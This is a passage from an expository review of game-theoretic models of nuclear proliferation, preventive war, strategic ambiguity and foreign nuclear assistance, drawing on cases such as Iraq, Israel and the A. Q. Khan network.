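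Bas and Coe have no general formula for k and study it partly through simulations. In this example, k is easy to calculate because A always keeps the whole stake. As in the monopoly model, A weighs a gain of 0.25 from each further period of peace against the risk of a permanent loss, which here has a present value of 1.8. On that comparison alone, A would attack once the chance of a weapon in the coming period passed about 14 per cent, which happens after four silent periods.

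A also waits because the next report may be reassuring. When A has just learned that B is at the first stage, its position is worth about 7.85, compared with 7.5 for war. After four silent periods, the risk of waiting one more period outweighs the gain from peace by about 0.016. But A also has a 15 per cent chance of learning that B is still at the first stage, which is worth about 0.047 today, so it waits. After six silent periods, the net loss from waiting has grown to 0.046 and the chance of reassurance is worth only 0.042, so A attacks, even though it thinks B is more likely than not to be still at the first stage.

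Out of 100 such rivalries, B gets the weapon in 52, and A attacks on proof in 36 and on suspicion alone in 12. In 7 of those 12, the war is mistaken because B is still at the first stage and A had more time than it thought. B is always arming in this model, whereas a mistaken war in Debs and Monteiro's game hits a B that was not arming.

In other cases k may be zero or infinite. If even a first-stage programme is too likely to succeed, k is zero and A attacks at once. If A's suspicion levels off too low to justify a war, k is infinite and A never attacks without proof.

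### Surprises and crises

Two rivalries that start with identical power, costs and technology can end very differently because B's progress and A's discoveries both depend on luck. B may pass both stages before A has reason to worry, much as the Soviet Union did in 1949. In the example, B has a 6 per cent chance of getting the weapon in the first period, when A knows that B is at the first stage. In half of the cases in which B succeeds, A's suspicion was 15 per cent or less at the start of the period. In these cases A judged the odds correctly and took a small risk, but B was lucky.

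The same process produces crises. After five silent periods, A is one period away from attacking. There is a 59 per cent chance that A hears nothing and goes to war, an 11 per cent chance that it finds proof and goes to war, and a 16 per cent chance that B finishes the weapon first. In the remaining 14 per cent of cases, A learns that B is still at the first stage, and the crisis ends without any change in either side's interests. A's suspicion then starts to build again from zero.

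Western estimates of Iran's programme followed a similar course. According to the appendix to *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, from 2003 to early 2005 the United States and Israel estimated that Iran was within four years of a weapon. New developments in 2005 apparently led Washington to change the expected date to 2010 at the earliest. Bas and Coe assume that one or both governments seriously considered attacking in 2003 and 2005, though they call this tentative because few of the relevant documents are public.

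The same appendix treats the Iraqi and Syrian programmes as clearly still at the first stage when Israel bombed their reactors in 1981 and 2007, since neither country had finished a suitable reactor. In the model, A would attack such a programme only if it had heard nothing for a long time or could not safely tolerate even an early programme. The strikes look instead like responses to proof of dangerous progress, possibly because Israel drew the line earlier than Bas and Coe do. A reactor was the only route to bomb material that either country was pursuing, so Israel may have seen its completion as the step it had to prevent. Real programmes aren't divided into stages, so whether a strike fits the model depends partly on where one puts the boundary.

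### Power, cost and speed

The table changes one feature of the example at a time. The figures for war include mistaken wars, and every percentage is a share of all rivalries.

| Change to the example | Silent periods before A attacks | B gets the weapon | War | Mistaken war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 52% | 48% | 7% |
| Larger shift (0.8 to 0.45) | 3 | 31% | 69% | 32% |
| Cheaper war (0.04 for each side) | 4 | 41% | 59% | 19% |
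| Faster first stage (ε = 0.25) | 3 | 35% | 65% | 24% |
| Faster second stage (λ = 0.4) | 3 | 39% | 61% | 32% |
| Worse monitoring (σ = 0.1) | 4 | 38% | 62% | 34% |
| Better monitoring (σ = 0.5) | 10 | 46% | 54% | under 0.1% |
| Very good monitoring (σ = 0.7) | 19 | 38% | 62% | under 0.1% |

A attacks earlier when the shift in power would be larger, which makes waiting riskier, or when war would be less damaging, which gives it less reason to wait. As a result, B succeeds less often and more wars are mistaken. Very small changes have no effect, because A decides only once per period and may still prefer to attack in the same one. Bas and Coe consider this realistic. They argue that reviewing a policy takes effort, so a government that has decided to tolerate a programme turns to other matters until time has passed or new intelligence has come in.

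A faster programme can leave B less likely to get the weapon. If λ rises only from 0.30 to 0.31, A still waits six periods, and B's chance of success rises from 52 to 53 per cent. The chance of a mistaken war doesn't change, because such a war happens only if B has never left the first stage. But if λ rises to 0.4, A attacks after three silent periods, and B's chance of success falls to 39 per cent because the earlier attack more than offsets B's extra speed. When A already waits only a few periods, removing one more reduces B's remaining chance by a larger proportion.

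A faster second stage also lowers A's suspicion, since B would probably have finished if it had got that far. After three silent periods, suspicion is 26 per cent with λ at 0.4, compared with 32 per cent at the earlier value. This can make A wait longer if the first stage is hard and the second only slightly easier, but in most of Bas and Coe's simulations the greater danger that B will succeed outweighs it. A faster first stage both brings the weapon closer and makes A more suspicious, so A nearly always attacks sooner if the change is large.

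Slowing a programme through sabotage or export controls can therefore make B more likely to get the weapon eventually, depending on how fast the programme was and how much it slows. Reducing λ from 0.4 to 0.3 raises B's chance of success from 39 to 52 per cent, but reducing it further to 0.2 lowers it to at most 45 per cent. Below about 0.14, A would never attack, so B would be certain to succeed in the end.

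Despite these figures, A does better against a slower rival. When λ falls from 0.4 to 0.3, A's position at the start improves from about 7.69 to 7.85, because A keeps the whole stake for longer and is less likely to fight. A government that judged a policy of delay only by how many rivals eventually got the weapon would miss this gain.

### Better monitoring

Better monitoring makes mistaken wars much rarer, because A rarely goes so long without a report that it attacks on suspicion. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance of a mistaken war falls from 34 to 7 per cent, but B's chance of getting the weapon rises from 38 to 52 per cent.

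Most of this increase comes from A's greater patience. If A kept attacking after four silent periods, the better monitoring would raise B's chance only to 41 per cent. But A now waits for six, because waiting is more likely to bring a report. The smaller, direct effect arises because each report that B is still at the first stage stops the count and gives B more attempts.

Alarming reports have the opposite effect, because A more often catches B at the second stage. Which kind of report matters more depends on how long A waits. If A attacked after a single silent period, B would succeed with probability ελ/[1 − (1 − ε)σ], which rises with σ. Most of B's attempts would then start from the first stage, and good news would keep A from attacking. If A attacked only on proof, B would succeed with probability λ/(λ + σ − λσ), which falls with σ. In the example, B's chance falls from 52 per cent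 at σ = 0.3 to 46 per cent at 0.5 and 38 per cent at 0.7. If a period is a year, σ = 0.5 means a definite report every two years on average, which is a lot to expect from spying on a secret programme.

In the model, A knowingly accepts the risk of waiting because an unnecessary war would be worse. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* suggests instead that good intelligence may make the United States complacent about a programme that has made little progress. A's position at the start of the model improves steadily as σ rises, from about 7.77 at 0.1 to 7.85 at 0.3 and 7.91 at 0.5, even though B's chance of success first rises and then falls.

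The two monitoring models differ most on how monitoring affects the likelihood of war. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a better chance of detecting B's decision to arm always makes war less likely, and good enough detection stops B from arming at all. In Bas and Coe's model, nothing stops B from trying to arm, so better monitoring affects only A's choice of when to attack. War becomes less likely as σ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, then more likely as A catches B at the second stage more often. At σ = 0.7, A is as likely to go to war as at 0.1, but almost none of its wars are mistaken.

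### What the model leaves out

As in the monopoly model, A can stop B only by fighting a decisive war, after which B cannot rebuild. Bas and Coe depart from this assumption in their own data by counting Iraq's programme after the 1981 strike as a new one, because it had to restart from the first stage.

B also cannot open its laboratories to show how little progress it has made. If it could, keeping them closed as A's patience ran out would give A reason to think B was at the second stage, and A's suspicion would rise much faster than the formula implies.

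A also knows ε and λ exactly and can trust every report. The American analysts who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 lacked this advantage. A government that overestimated the difficulty of the second stage would wait too long and be surprised more often than the example suggests. If some reports were false, a reassuring one would reduce A's suspicion without removing it. A might also want more than one alarming report before attacking, and mistaken wars would be more common.

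The belief formula depends especially on the assumption that A learns at once when B succeeds. A can then always take some reassurance from silence, because it means B has not finished yet. In practice a state can have a weapon before its rivals know. Bas and Coe note that nobody knows for certain in which year Israel or Pakistan got theirs, and they infer that by 2001 the United States believed North Korea had got the bomb sometime in the mid-1990s. If B could finish in secret, then after five silent periods in the example A would have to put the chance that B had passed the first stage at 67 per cent instead of 41, and the chance that B already had the weapon at 45 per cent. An attack meant to prevent B from arming might therefore start a war with an armed rival.

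## Keeping rivals unsure whether one has the weapons

B may benefit from strategic ambiguity, which means deliberately leaving others unsure whether it has a weapon. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s, yet it obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows how such behaviour can be rational. If A attacks because it fears that B is arming, an unarmed B has a reason to prove that it is unarmed, but doing so would also reveal its weakness to attackers who look for weak targets.

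### A game with inspectors

In the game, state A has advanced weapons and state B starts without them. B decides in secret whether to pay k for an attempt to get them, and only B learns whether the attempt succeeded. B then decides whether to admit inspectors, who cost little and never make mistakes. Finally, A decides whether to attack B.

B does not know how much A would gain from an attack. A may be a dove, which would lose by attacking even an unarmed B; a hawk, which would gain so much that it attacks whether or not B is armed; or an opportunist, which attacks only if B is unarmed.

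A, in turn, does not know whether B is normal or "crazy", Baliga and Sjöström's term for a type that might share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can check whether B has weapons but not what it intends to do with them.

Suppose A's payoff from attacking is 10 lower if B is armed. If A leaves B armed, A loses 2 if B is normal and 22 if B is crazy. One B in ten is crazy, so the average loss is 4. An A that would gain between 0 and 6 by attacking an unarmed B is then an opportunist. Suppose also that 20 per cent of possible A's are doves, 20 per cent are hawks and 60 per cent are opportunists, whose gains are spread evenly between 0 and 6. Every A, even a dove, would attack a B that it knew to be both armed and crazy. An attack lowers B's payoff by 24 if B is unarmed and by 4 if it is armed. Trying to arm lowers B's payoff by 7.5 and succeeds half the time.

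If B's weapons are always revealed, an unarmed B is vulnerable to every A except the doves and loses 0.8 × 24 = 19.2 on average. An armed B is vulnerable only to hawks and loses 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on average. A 50 per cent chance of becoming armed is therefore worth 0.5 × (19.2 − 0.8) = 9.2, which is more than 7.5, so every B tries to arm.

If nothing is ever revealed, the weapon cannot deter anyone and only reduces the damage when A attacks. The value of an attempt to arm is then 10 (0.5 × 20) multiplied by the chance of an attack. A normal B is indifferent between trying and not trying if that chance is 75 per cent. For A to attack that often, a normal B must try to arm about 31 per cent of the time. A crazy B, which values the weapon more, always tries.

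The table shows how the result depends on the cost of arming.

| | Normal B tries to arm | B gets the weapon | A attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons always revealed | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Never revealed, k = 5 or less | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Never revealed, k = 5.5 | 86% | 44% | 55% |
| Never revealed, k = 6.5 | 58% | 31% | 65% |
| Never revealed, k = 7.5 | 31% | 19% | 75% |

Ambiguity can therefore substitute for real weapons when weapons are fairly expensive. If they are cheap, B arms anyway. If they cost more than 7.6 in this example, a normal B may stay unarmed even if A can see whether it is armed, and the conventional case for inspections is correct. At costs between 7 and 7.6, every type of A prefers ambiguity. Hawks and doves would not use the information from inspections, and opportunists gain more from facing fewer armed rivals than they lose by acting without knowing whether B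 is armed.

In this example, with k at 7.5, A attacks more often under ambiguity than when weapons are revealed, and B loses an average of 18 instead of 17.5. An unarmed B does slightly better, because opportunists who stand to gain very little hold back. But an armed B is attacked by opportunists who would have left it alone had they known it was armed.

An armed B does not try to avoid these attacks by showing its weapons, because A would conclude that B was crazy and attack. Baliga and Sjöström defend this inference by arguing that a crazy B values keeping its weapons in peacetime more, and so would be more eager to avert an attack by showing them. But with the same numbers, there is also an equilibrium in which B reveals everything. In that equilibrium, A expects every B to arm, so it learns nothing about B's intentions from seeing the weapons. The model does not determine which of these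 expectations two governments will share.

### Unverifiable statements

Before B decides whether to arm, A can make a non-binding statement that does not directly affect its payoff. B's own assurances would be useless, because a crazy B would also claim to be normal. A's statements can matter because different types of A want different things.

When k is 6.5, there is an equilibrium in which 27 per cent of A's, all of them opportunists, make a tough statement that amounts to demanding inspections. B then always tries to arm, and admits inspectors if it succeeds. All other A's make a conciliatory statement, after which a normal B tries to arm only 70 per cent of the time and never reveals the result. Hawks are conciliatory, like doves, because they want B to be weak when they attack.

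B must therefore judge how many of the conciliatory A's are hawks. If hawks were much more common than doves, B would arm anyway and the equilibrium would not hold. Baliga and Sjöström expect few hawks when the weapons are very powerful, since hardly anyone would attack a nuclear-armed state without strong evidence that it was about to share its weapons with terrorists.

### When doubt invites attack

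Baliga and Sjöström briefly consider another kind of A, a "tough dove", which does not want to attack an unarmed B but would attack an armed one to remove the danger. Suppose this A loses 1 by attacking an unarmed B and 3 by attacking an armed one. If it does not attack, it loses nothing when B is unarmed and 4 on average when B is armed. It then attacks if it thinks B is more likely than not to be armed. Ambiguity could therefore provoke an attack, whereas proof that B was unarmed would ensure peace.

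B may face an opportunist and a tough dove at the same time. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, models a state with one adversary inclined to attack if the state is weak and another inclined to attack if it is growing strong. Whether ambiguity is an equilibrium depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is. If B misjudges either adversary, the doubt it creates to deter one may provoke the other.

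### How cheap strikes can embolden a rival

B may also run this risk because it expects a limited punishment. In *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020), A can see B's effort to become stronger, but B does not know how A will respond. A can accept B's growth, go to war, or "hassle" B with limited operations such as air strikes and cyberattacks that undo part of the growth. B knows roughly how good A is at hassling, but only A knows exactly.

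B pursues an increase of t in its chance of winning. A can reduce this by h at a cost of h²/F, where F measures A's skill at hassling. A's best choice is h = F/2, and A prefers war to hassling once t exceeds cA + cB + F/4. The costs of war, cA and cB, are one-off amounts here because the two sides settle the dispute only once.

In one of Schram's examples, each side starts with an even chance of winning, and war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.4. F is 0.5 with probability 20 per cent and 0.7 otherwise. B can choose t = 0.625, which avoids war, or t = 0.675, which leads to war if A is the less skilled type. The safe choice is worth 0.395 to B on average and the risky one 0.36, so B chooses the safe one and there is no war.

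Now suppose A becomes better at hassling and B knows it, so that F is either 0.6 or 1.3. The two limits move to 0.65 and 0.825. The safe choice is now worth only 0.17, because the more skilled A would undo most of B's growth. The risky choice is worth 0.24, so B takes the risk, and the chance of war rises from zero to 20 per cent. A gains nothing from its improvement in either case, and the more skilled A is worse off than before.

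Better hassling can also hurt A without causing war. If an improvement narrows the difference between more and less skilled types of A, B can judge more precisely how much A will tolerate, and A gains less from B's uncertainty. Schram proves that these are the only two ways better hassling harms A in his model. The basic version leaves out the cost of building the programme. If building it were expensive, sufficiently good hassling could still deter B.

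Schram applies the model to Iraq. When Iraq obstructed inspectors in 1998, the United States responded with Operation Desert Fox, a four-day bombing campaign. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike. Schram infers that American skill at limited strikes encouraged Saddam to keep inspectors out, which led to a full invasion.

To apply the model, Schram has to count keeping inspectors out as an investment in future strength, although Iraq was not building the weapons that Washington feared. The records also fit a simpler explanation, which is that Iraqi leaders doubted American willingness to accept casualties. In one recorded conversation with Saddam, an adviser predicted air strikes instead of troops because of the American experience in Somalia. Iraqi leaders could have had this doubt even if American air strikes had been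 less effective.

### Iraq's audiences

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, led by Charles Duelfer, searched for the weapons and interviewed captured officials. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a section of its report, concludes that Saddam's main goal from 1991 to 2003 was to end United Nations sanctions while keeping his regime secure, and that he also wanted to keep the ability to rebuild his weapons later. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s, and that his weapons had deterred the American-led coalition from going further than liberating Kuwait in 1991.

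Saddam's senior officials regarded Iran as Iraq's main enemy, with Israel a distant second. Saddam did not consider the United States a natural adversary, and by late 2002 he had persuaded himself that it would not attack. He needed to convince the Security Council that the weapons were gone so that sanctions would end, while leaving enough doubt to deter Iran.

There is direct evidence that Saddam Hussein wanted his enemies to be unsure whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. According to a study of Iraqi decision-making by Woods, Lacey and Williamson, cited by Baliga and Sjöström, when Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, he rejected a suggestion that the regime remove all doubt, because he thought this would embolden his enemies to attack. RFE/RL, reporting Duelfer's testimony to the Senate, describes a strategy of deliberate ambiguity aimed mainly at Iran.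 Many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had the weapons.

Other evidence makes the motive less clear. *Regime Strategic Intent* warns that detainees feared prosecution and often shifted blame. It also reports that between 1998 and 2003 Iraqi leaders considered Iran a long-term danger but a low immediate risk. Saddam told the FBI that he kept inspectors out because Iran might learn of Iraq's weaknesses. He would have had this reason even if nobody had believed Iraq had forbidden weapons.

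Iraq also does not show that ambiguity replaced real weapons in the way Baliga and Sjöström's model describes. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam avoided starting a new programme because it might have undone his progress against the sanctions. He hoped to resume work once they ended, so ambiguity was at best a temporary substitute.

### The cheater's dilemma

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) puts more weight on the difficulty of admitting to past concealment. Iraq had to decide how much to reveal about its weapons, but further revelations made an end to sanctions unlikely, and continued denial kept them in place. It hid its biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995, and admitting it then also meant admitting years of deception.

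Saddam's subordinates made the problem worse. The Belfer Center's seminar summary *Cheater's Dilemma* explains that the regime secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991 and disbanded the programmes soon afterwards. Yet officials kept acting as if they had something to hide, even after Saddam ordered full cooperation with inspectors in August 1995.

This behaviour is hard to explain as strategic ambiguity. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, B is a single decision-maker and can show whether it has weapons at any time by admitting inspectors, whereas Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence it needed to prove its innocence, and its officials did not reliably carry out orders to cooperate. Still, an inability to prove innocence does not explain why Saddam refused to remove the doubt when someone suggested it. Deliberate ambiguity and failed disclosure probably both contributed, perhaps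 to different degrees at different times.

Iraq also had to believe that disclosure would help. The central problem in *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) is that a threat gives its target a reason to comply only if compliance will avert the punishment. Pauly's chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, rates the credibility of assurances that it would as medium or high in the periods from 1991 to 1995 when Iraq made concessions, and as low in 1994 and from 1996 to 1998, when Iraq made none. These ratings are Pauly's own judgments, but they suggest that Iraq's reluctance depended on more than its wish to deter Iran.

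The year 2002 is an exception, since Saddam readmitted inspectors even though Pauly rates American assurances as low. According to The Independent, Duelfer thought that Saddam did not understand the effect of the 11 September 2001 attacks until President George W. Bush's speech in January 2002, and that he gave way on inspections far too late. Duelfer later called the admission of inspectors a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles, according to PBS (2004), but American officials did not interpret it that way at the time.

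### A mistaken preventive war?

Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?* that the invasion fits their model of hidden arming. The United States feared that an Iraqi nuclear weapon would greatly reduce its power over Iraq, and it expected the costs of war to be low. After 11 September, it was less confident that it would detect a secret programme in time and more afraid of what would follow if it failed. The inspections that began in late 2002 produced ambiguous results, so the United States attacked a country that was not arming.

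The same reasoning explains why the United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme. North Korea could have inflicted heavy losses with conventional weapons, so a war would have been far more damaging. A North Korean bomb would also have changed less, because the United States already had few options against North Korea.

David Lake, a political scientist who replied to Debs and Monteiro, thinks their account misses the central puzzle, which is why Saddam continued to obscure the facts in autumn 2002, when the United States clearly intended to attack and he had every reason to reveal them. Lake argues that Saddam was also addressing Iran and a potentially rebellious Shia majority at home. Debs and Monteiro answer that Saddam had faced several audiences for more than a decade, so their existence cannot explain why war came in 2003. That is a good reply on the timing,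 but it does not explain why Saddam failed to prove that he had no weapons. In their model, B does not have the option of proving this.

Lake also argues that everyone in the U.S. administration was convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons. Debs and Monteiro respond that officials could not be certain either way and acted because they could not rule out the danger. If Lake is right, the invasion was closer to a response to a false alarm, which Debs and Monteiro's game excludes, than to a calculated gamble on incomplete evidence.

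His third objection is that the administration considered the cost of removing Saddam but neglected the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. In the model, a state A that underestimates the costs of war will attack on too little suspicion, but the model cannot explain why the administration made that error. Debs and Monteiro claim only to explain why war was more likely after 2001 and against Iraq.

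Their reading also holds only if prevention was the real motive. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides scholars into a security school, which stresses Iraq's suspected weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which argues that the United States fought to preserve and extend its dominance. If the security school is right, the United States resembled a tough dove, and earlier proof of disarmament might have prevented the war. The United States was closer to a hawk if the hegemony school is right, and Saddam could then have gained little by removing doubt about his weapons.

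### Israel's undeclared arsenal

Israel also practises ambiguity, but it has nuclear weapons. It does not declare them, and it has not signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Baliga and Sjöström quote a journalist's description of this policy as a way to create a deterrent "without making it explicit". Israel wants to deter its neighbours, but an open declaration could bring sanctions or encourage an arms race in the Middle East. The policy is therefore also meant to make it easier for other governments to tolerate the arsenal.

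North Korea once gave a similar reason for being vague. Its vice foreign minister told visiting American scientists that the United States might act against his country in response to a report that it already had nuclear weapons.

Baliga and Sjöström's model fits Israel's policy only in part. Like Israel, an armed B in the model hides its weapons for fear of how A would react. But A is unsure whether B is armed, whereas Israel's rivals have long assumed that it is. Israel therefore does not rely on doubt to deter them, and withholds an official admission instead. The model cannot represent the effect of such an admission, because A's decision depends only on what it believes about B's weapons and intentions, so a public declaration of something A already knows would change nothing.

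Israel's silence about its arsenal has not removed the incentive for others to arm. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam was aware of the arsenal and implied that Iraq would resume its own programmes after sanctions ended, to restore a "strategic balance".

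## Foreign help, smuggling networks and spies as sources of speed

In 1958 Israel's nuclear programme consisted of an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. Nine years later, after France had supplied much of what the programme lacked, Israel assembled its first weapon. In the models, such help would appear only as a higher arrival probability λ. Bas and Coe tie λ to a state's technological level and its skill at espionage, but they take its value as given and study its effects.

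A modest change in λ can determine whether A attacks. In the monopoly example, A attacks if λ is above 6.6 per cent, so a supplier that cut B's average wait from twenty periods to ten would cause a war.

### What suppliers pass on

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either is the hardest part of a weapons programme. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, counts three kinds of help as sensitive nuclear assistance: help designing and building weapons, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and help with plants that could make such material by enriching uranium or reprocessing used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Kroenig excludes reactors, uranium mining, scientific exchanges, and the aircraft or missiles that might carry a bomb. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* adds that the transfer must be state-sponsored, which excludes purely private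 smuggling.

Kroenig found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000. The table's last column gives the year of the first weapon or test for those that had one by 2009.

| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Kind of help | First weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment | 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Reprocessing, weapon design | 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Reprocessing | – |
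| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | 1990 |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Reprocessing | – |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Reprocessing | – |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment | – |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | Reprocessing | – |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | – |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Reprocessing | – |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | – |
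| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | 2006 |

France gave Israel the most complete nuclear assistance. It built a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, handed over a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israelis observe French nuclear tests. China received parts for its plants from the Soviet Union between 1958 and 1960, and from 1981 to 1986 it gave Pakistan enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. Pakistan later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

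Kroenig lists four ways in which foreign help speeds up a programme. The recipient gets designs that already work, makes fewer failed attempts, spends less, and gives other countries less time to stop it. By contrast, Iraq, which had little help, tried and failed to enrich uranium by several methods between 1981 and 1991 before settling on another. The United States strongly opposed an Israeli bomb, but by the time its intelligence agencies understood how far French help had taken Israel, it had few options left. In Bas and Coe's two-stage model, such help raises ε, the chance that B passes the first stage, and so leaves A less time to receive a report.

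### Why a state would help another get the bomb

Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, argues that suppliers of nuclear technology decide based on who they expect to lose power when the weapon spreads. He finds no support in his data for economic motives, including the common explanation that poor countries sell the technology because they need the money.

In a talk on his later book, Kroenig (2010) calls a state powerful relative to another if it could invade that country. Such a state loses most when the other country gets the bomb. It can no longer intervene safely, its threats are less believable, and a regional crisis may draw it in. Its offers of protection also become less valuable to a country with its own arsenal. A state that could never have invaded loses none of these advantages, and may gain if the new weapon restrains one of its rivals.

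Kroenig concludes that a state is more likely to provide nuclear help if it is weak relative to the recipient, if the two share an enemy, and if it does not depend on a superpower for its security. France and Israel shared an enemy in Nasser's Egypt, as Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Exporting the Bomb* notes. Kroenig also uses the theory to explain why Russia and China have been reluctant to pressure Iran. An Iranian bomb would threaten them less than it would the United States, and might benefit them by restraining American power.

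Soviet help to China fits less well, because the Soviet Union was a superpower and China was its neighbour. But the two shared an enemy, and after the 1958 crisis in the Taiwan Strait, Moscow feared an American attack on China and wanted China to be able to deter one. According to a review in Pacific Affairs, Kroenig describes this help as grudging and says it came only after Beijing accused Moscow of not supporting China.

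The models leave out suppliers with motives of their own. If Kroenig is right, help tends to go to countries whose bomb would do great harm to some stronger state. Outsiders would then raise λ in the rivalries where p would fall furthest, which would give A a second reason to attack.

### How much difference it makes

Kroenig estimated the risk that a country would acquire its first nuclear weapon in a given year, using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. The coefficient for sensitive help is 2.093, which means that a recipient's yearly risk is about 8.1 times (e²·⁰⁹³) that of an otherwise similar country. Kroenig reports this as an increase of 711 per cent.

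The 18 countries that had weapons programmes are a better comparison for the models, because in Bas and Coe's work B is always trying to get the weapon. In this group, help multiplies the risk by about 4.4. In the monopoly example, this would raise λ from 2 per cent to almost 9 per cent, and A would attack a rival it would otherwise have tolerated. In Kroenig's estimates, industry has a larger effect than help. Among all 156 countries, one that produces steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity has about 31 times the risk of one below that level.

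The estimate of 4.4 is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.1 to 17. Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons in the period, only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help. Kroenig reports that the effect remains if he removes any one of these three from the data, but is no longer statistically significant if he removes two. He finds this unsurprising, since only one successful recipient is then left. Even so, it means the statistics add little to what we can learn from studying the three cases.

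Suppliers may also choose countries that would have succeeded anyway. Kroenig addresses this by comparing recipients with the non-recipients most similar in wealth, security threats, alliances and other measured characteristics, which raises the estimated effect to about thirteen times. But a supplier may pick a country because its government is determined or its scientists are good, and his data include neither. In his case comparisons, he says Egypt failed to get the bomb because nobody would give it substantial help, but his own list includes French help to Egypt in 1980.

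Studies also disagree about whether ordinary civilian help makes nuclear weapons more likely. Kroenig finds that countries that got help building research or power reactors were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He suggests that some countries accept civilian technology in exchange for giving up the bomb. Fuhrmann, in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, finds that civilian help also raises the odds of getting a weapon. *Supply to Deny* argues that studies of the dangers of nuclear assistance have overshadowed its use in preventing proliferation. A might therefore overestimate or underestimate the threat from a reactor contract.

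### The Khan network

Weapons programmes get supplies from firms and illicit networks as well as from states, as Carnegie (2010) points out. The best-known network formed around A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who had stolen centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European nuclear fuel consortium. Centrifuges are fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. Between 1987 and 2002, Khan helped supply Iran, Libya and North Korea with nuclear technology. Libya also received a weapon design. Many suspect that Iran and North Korea did too, but Kroenig knew of no firm evidence.

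Scholars disagree about how far the network acted for the Pakistani state. Kroenig calls its transfers state-sponsored "according to any reasonable definition", because heads of state and army chiefs actively supported them. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, describes Khan as working under "little to no oversight". Both could be right, since a government can approve of a policy without supervising the person who carries it out. This disagreement hardly affects Kroenig's estimate of the effect of help, because Libya and North Korea first received help only three years before his data end. It matters more for his theory of why states provide help, because if Khan acted largely on his own and for profit, the network would be an example of the economic motive that Kroenig rejects.

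Montgomery also doubts that the network sped up proliferation. Urenco had abandoned the centrifuge design before Khan stole it, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge and had to rework its enrichment programme when it switched to Khan's. Montgomery cites an estimate by Scott Kemp that Pakistan's eventual design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for programmes that developed simpler centrifuges themselves.

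Libya and Iran received the same difficult centrifuge design, often as used or broken parts. Khan said that they lacked the necessary infrastructure, trained staff and know-how. Iran recognised that the centrifuge was poor but could not test one based on a new design until 2009. A 2007 American estimate, cited by Kroenig, had given 2009 as the earliest year Iran might be able to produce a nuclear weapon. North Korea did better, choosing a superior Pakistani design and making the parts itself, probably by 2009. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not bring that test forward.

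Montgomery (2005) made a similar argument before North Korea's first test, writing in *Ringing In Proliferation* that Iran, North Korea and Libya had been unable to cut their development times significantly. He recommended concentrating on suppliers such as Pakistan, because their customers depended on them for knowledge that the equipment did not provide.

The network also made its customers easier to watch, because their centrifuges used the same parts and so intelligence agencies knew what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and in 2003 they followed parts from the factory to a ship, the BBC China, and had the ship stopped. Knowledge of the design later helped others sabotage Iran's enrichment plant. In Bas and Coe's model of a watched programme, the network would therefore have raised σ, the chance that A learns which stage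 B has reached, while adding less to B's speed than the network's customers had hoped.

A supplier may offer help in order to learn about the recipient. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* models a donor that wants to prevent proliferation but does not know how competent the recipient is. Technical help brings the recipient closer to a weapon, but the donor sometimes accepts that risk because helping reveals how well the recipient's scientists work, which lets the donor better judge what else to offer.

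### What blueprints leave out

Montgomery mainly attributes slow progress to a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. The CIA's *Tacit Knowledge as Factor* applies the term to what engineers learn by building an atomic bomb. A centrifuge must spin at roughly the speed of sound without crashing, and new teams usually learn to do this by failing. Plans for one country may also require materials, machine tools and suppliers that another does not have.

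Poor organisation can waste even good technology. Montgomery quotes the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who asked, "Why are there so few nuclear weapons states?" Many more countries could build the bomb than have done so, and the gap keeps growing. Drawing on Hymans and others, Montgomery argues that regimes built around personal rule, apart from military ones, seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often but succeed less often, because they manage their programmes badly. The countries that most want foreign help are therefore often the least able to use it.

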